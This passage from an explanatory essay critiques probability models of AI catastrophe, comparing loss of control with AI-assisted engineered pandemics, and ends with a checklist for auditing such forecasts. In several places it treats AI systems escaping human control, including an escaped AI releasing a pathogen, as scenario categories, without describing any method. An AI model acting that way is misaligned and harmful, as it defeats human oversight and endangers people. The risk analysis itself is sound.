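The percentages for no recovery come from dividing the last row by the catastrophe row. The entrants concluded that the other routes deserve about as much attention as loss of control, and recommended work on engineered pandemics and nuclear war in particular.

The 6.0% covers biological misuse together with permanent dictatorship, the slow erosion of human values and several other outcomes. The entrants didn't split it up, so biological misuse could account for hardly any of it or nearly all of it. The endpoint is also much broader than Ada's, since it includes collapse and dystopia within the next thousand years.

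The 36% depends partly on a judgement about pandemics that many people would dispute. The entrants think losing 95% of the population would be enough to cause a permanent collapse, because the survivors couldn't reach the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. They also expect attackers with AGI to have a large advantage over defenders. A commenter replied that the usual defences, such as early detection, quarantine and fast vaccine production, would also work against an AI-assisted pandemic. If the 36% were halved, the other routes would contribute 3.0% and the total would fall to 8.7%.

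The entrants put most of their work into the 16 scenarios, but the total is most sensitive to the 26% chance of catastrophe. That figure multiplies everything else, so halving it halves the total. Changing a probability in the scenarios only alters the mixture. For example, the entrants found that their conclusion still held when they made a fast transition much less likely. They acknowledge that they took the 26% from other people's forecasts because they had no time to model it themselves.

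### Dividing by the chance of AGI

The step from 17% to 26% deserves a closer look. Write x for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and y for the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is an average of the two:

17% = 65% × x + 35% × y

Dividing 17% by 65% gives x only if y is zero, that is, if no AI catastrophe can happen without AGI by 2070. But AGI might arrive in 2080 and cause a catastrophe in 2090, and people might misuse a less capable system long before then. The second possibility matters especially for the biological branch, because someone planning an attack doesn't need an AI that can do every job.

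If y is 10%, then x is (17% − 3.5%) / 65%, or about 21%. If the arrival of AGI made no difference, x would be 17%. The 26% is therefore an upper bound, given the 17% and the 65%. A higher chance of AGI by 2070 would lower that bound, to 21% if the chance were 80%. The entrants took Cotra's forecast to imply a chance above 65%.

At 21%, loss of control contributes about 4.6% and the other routes 4.8%, so the total falls from 11.7% to 9.4%. The split between them stays the same, so the problem matters to readers who want to quote the total but not to those who only want to know which route is larger.

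### When more biological risk lowers the total

Now suppose that new evidence about biological misuse persuades the entrants to move ten points of branch weight from loss of control to the other routes. The weights become 25% and 75%. Ten points of weight are 2.6 percentage points of catastrophe, and those now have a 36% chance of being unrecoverable instead of 63%. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 26%, the total changes by

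2.6 × (36% − 63%) = −0.7 points

So the entrants would conclude that humanity is safer after learning that biological misuse is a bigger danger. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives this odd result because they must subtract from one branch every catastrophe they add to the other.

If AI makes it easier for people to cause epidemics, there is usually no reason why fewer AI systems should escape control. The 2.6 points are then new catastrophes on top of the old ones. The chance of catastrophe rises from 26% to 28.6%, and the total changes by

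2.6 × 36% = +0.9 points

The branch weight of the other routes rises only from 65% to 68% in this version, because the total number of catastrophes also grows.

The total shouldn't move at all when a case is only relabelled. Suppose the entrants had counted an escaped AI that releases a pathogen as loss of control, and now count it under the other routes. This doesn't change the survivors' prospects, so the case should keep its chance of no recovery instead of taking the new branch's lower average.

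In practice some new catastrophes may replace old ones, for example if a terrible epidemic stops AI development before anyone loses control of it. The total still rises as long as fewer than about 57% of the new catastrophes (36% divided by 63%, before rounding) replace a loss of control. A forecaster who works with branch weights therefore has to decide what happens to the other branches before changing one of them. Ada's method makes this easier to get right, since she can raise her biological row and leave the others alone.

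### One calculation from end to end

Suppose Ben replaces his invented biological numbers with published ones. He starts with the Forecasting Research Institute's yearly rates for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which were 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% with more capable AI. He assumes the rate stays constant for 75 years.

Multiplying by 75 gives about 0.2 expected epidemics at the lower rate and 1.1 at the higher one. An expected number can be above one because there may be several epidemics. Ben wants this number here, and not the 68% chance of at least one epidemic, because each epidemic is another chance of extinction. If each has a 1% chance of ending that way, the higher rate gives a contribution of about 1.1%. Multiplying 68% by 1% would give only 0.7%, because it ignores every epidemic after the first. (At his old entry probability of 10%, the difference was too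 small to matter.)

He varies the conditional probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Both ends are a tenth of those in the earlier range. He lowers the bottom end to include the view of people who are almost certain that somebody would escape, and the top end because he thinks 10% is too high to combine with the higher rate. That combination would give the branch a probability of nearly 11%, over three times Ord's estimate for all engineered pandemics.

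| Chance that one epidemic ends in extinction | Contribution at 0.3% a year | Contribution at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Ben's other branches add up to 4.9%, so his total could be anything from 4.9% to 6.0%. For somebody whose other branches add up to only 0.4%, the total would run from 0.4% to 1.5%, and biological misuse could be nearly three quarters of it or practically none. (All these contributions include epidemics that people cause without AI, so the branch itself should be somewhat smaller.)

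The extinction conditional clearly affects the total more than the yearly rate does. Changing the rate from the left column to the right multiplies the contribution by five, and changing the conditional from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by a thousand. When the conditional is 1 in 1,000, the rate moves the total by about 0.09 percentage points. The conditional moves it by 0.2 points at the lower rate and 1.1 at the higher one.

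Most of the research is about the yearly rate. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result of the trial with beginners and showed them each other's forecasts, the range of forecasts narrowed noticeably. That is progress on the rate, but even if we knew the rate exactly, the contribution could still vary by a factor of a thousand.

A swing also doesn't measure how likely the input is to change. In its project with sceptical and worried forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would change people's minds by 2030, and accounted for how likely each answer was. In its example of one of the more informative kinds of question, a worried forecaster starts at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The average size of the change is about 7.5 points. For a sceptic who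 starts at 1%, a similar question moves the forecast to 3.4% or 0.4%, an average change of just under 1 point.

Ben can do the same for a repeat of the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues' respondents said that a fivefold uplift would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. Suppose he gives that result a 20% chance. To be consistent, he must expect the risk to fall to 0.2% otherwise, because 20% × 0.7% + 80% × 0.2% is 0.3%. With a conditional of 1%, his total would rise by 0.3 percentage points or fall by 0.075, an average change of 0.12. With a conditional of 0.01%, the average change would be a hundred times smaller. But he shouldn't add up the changes from several such trials, because their results would probably be correlated. The institute has the same difficulty with its own questions and doesn't know how people would respond to combinations of answers.

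### What a small movement leaves out

It would be a mistake to conclude from the top row of Ben's table that AI-assisted epidemics don't matter. At 0.3% a year, and with Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected number of deaths over 75 years is about 560,000. If one epidemic in 100,000 ended in extinction, the expected deaths from extinction would be about 18,000, for a population of eight billion. Nearly all the harm to people alive at the time would come from epidemics that humanity survived, and the total estimate leaves out all of it. At 1 in 100 the proportions reverse, with about 18 million expected deaths from extinction. (Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations will give extinction more weight in both cases.)

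Pathogens also make up a larger share of the superforecasters' total for catastrophe than of their total for extinction. They account for 1.2% of the extinction total. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and pathogens account for 1.8 percentage points of that, or about a fifth.

Decisions about safeguards also depend on their drawbacks. Suppose a set of safeguards cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.5% to 0.3%. If an epidemic had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, Ben's total would fall by only about 0.0009 percentage points, but the safeguards would also prevent an expected 0.9 epidemics and more than two million deaths by 2100. They would probably be worthwhile if they only required companies to check orders for synthetic DNA, but might not be if they delayed a lot of medical research. None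 of the sensitivity tests includes such delays.

Sometimes a large change in an estimate makes no difference to a decision. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, a publicly available AI system causes an extra $67.9 billion of harm a year. When they assumed that AI defences would cancel three quarters of the harm from the simplest attacks, the estimate fell by more than half, to $30.7 billion. This was still far above the $1 billion they used as a reference point for catastrophic harm, so their verdict on public release stayed the same, though they stress that the inputs are rough.

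Some people think this is true of extinction risk as well. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. That seems too strong for expensive policies, because a country might accept much greater sacrifices to avoid the larger risk. But the sceptic is probably right about cheap precautions, and for those, whether the biological branch adds 0.1 points or 1 point may not change what anybody should do.

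### Auditing someone else's total

1. Find the endpoint and the date, and check whether the total counts the whole risk or only the part that AI adds.
2. Ask for the biological entry probability and extinction conditional separately. If the forecaster has only a total, nobody can test the biological assumption.
3. Write out the conditional in full. It should start from the same death toll and the same causes as the entry event, and it should be clear whether it covers one epidemic or all of them.
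4. Pick an awkward case, such as an escaped AI that releases a pathogen, and see whether it falls in exactly one branch.
5. Check that the branch and the total come from the same people. If they are group medians, don't expect them to add up.
6. Double the biological figure, then try the lowest and highest figures you could defend, and work out the total each time.
7. If the model uses branch weights, find out what happens to the chance of catastrophe when one weight changes.
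8. Ask which decision depends on the total, and whether any of the totals you have just calculated would change it.
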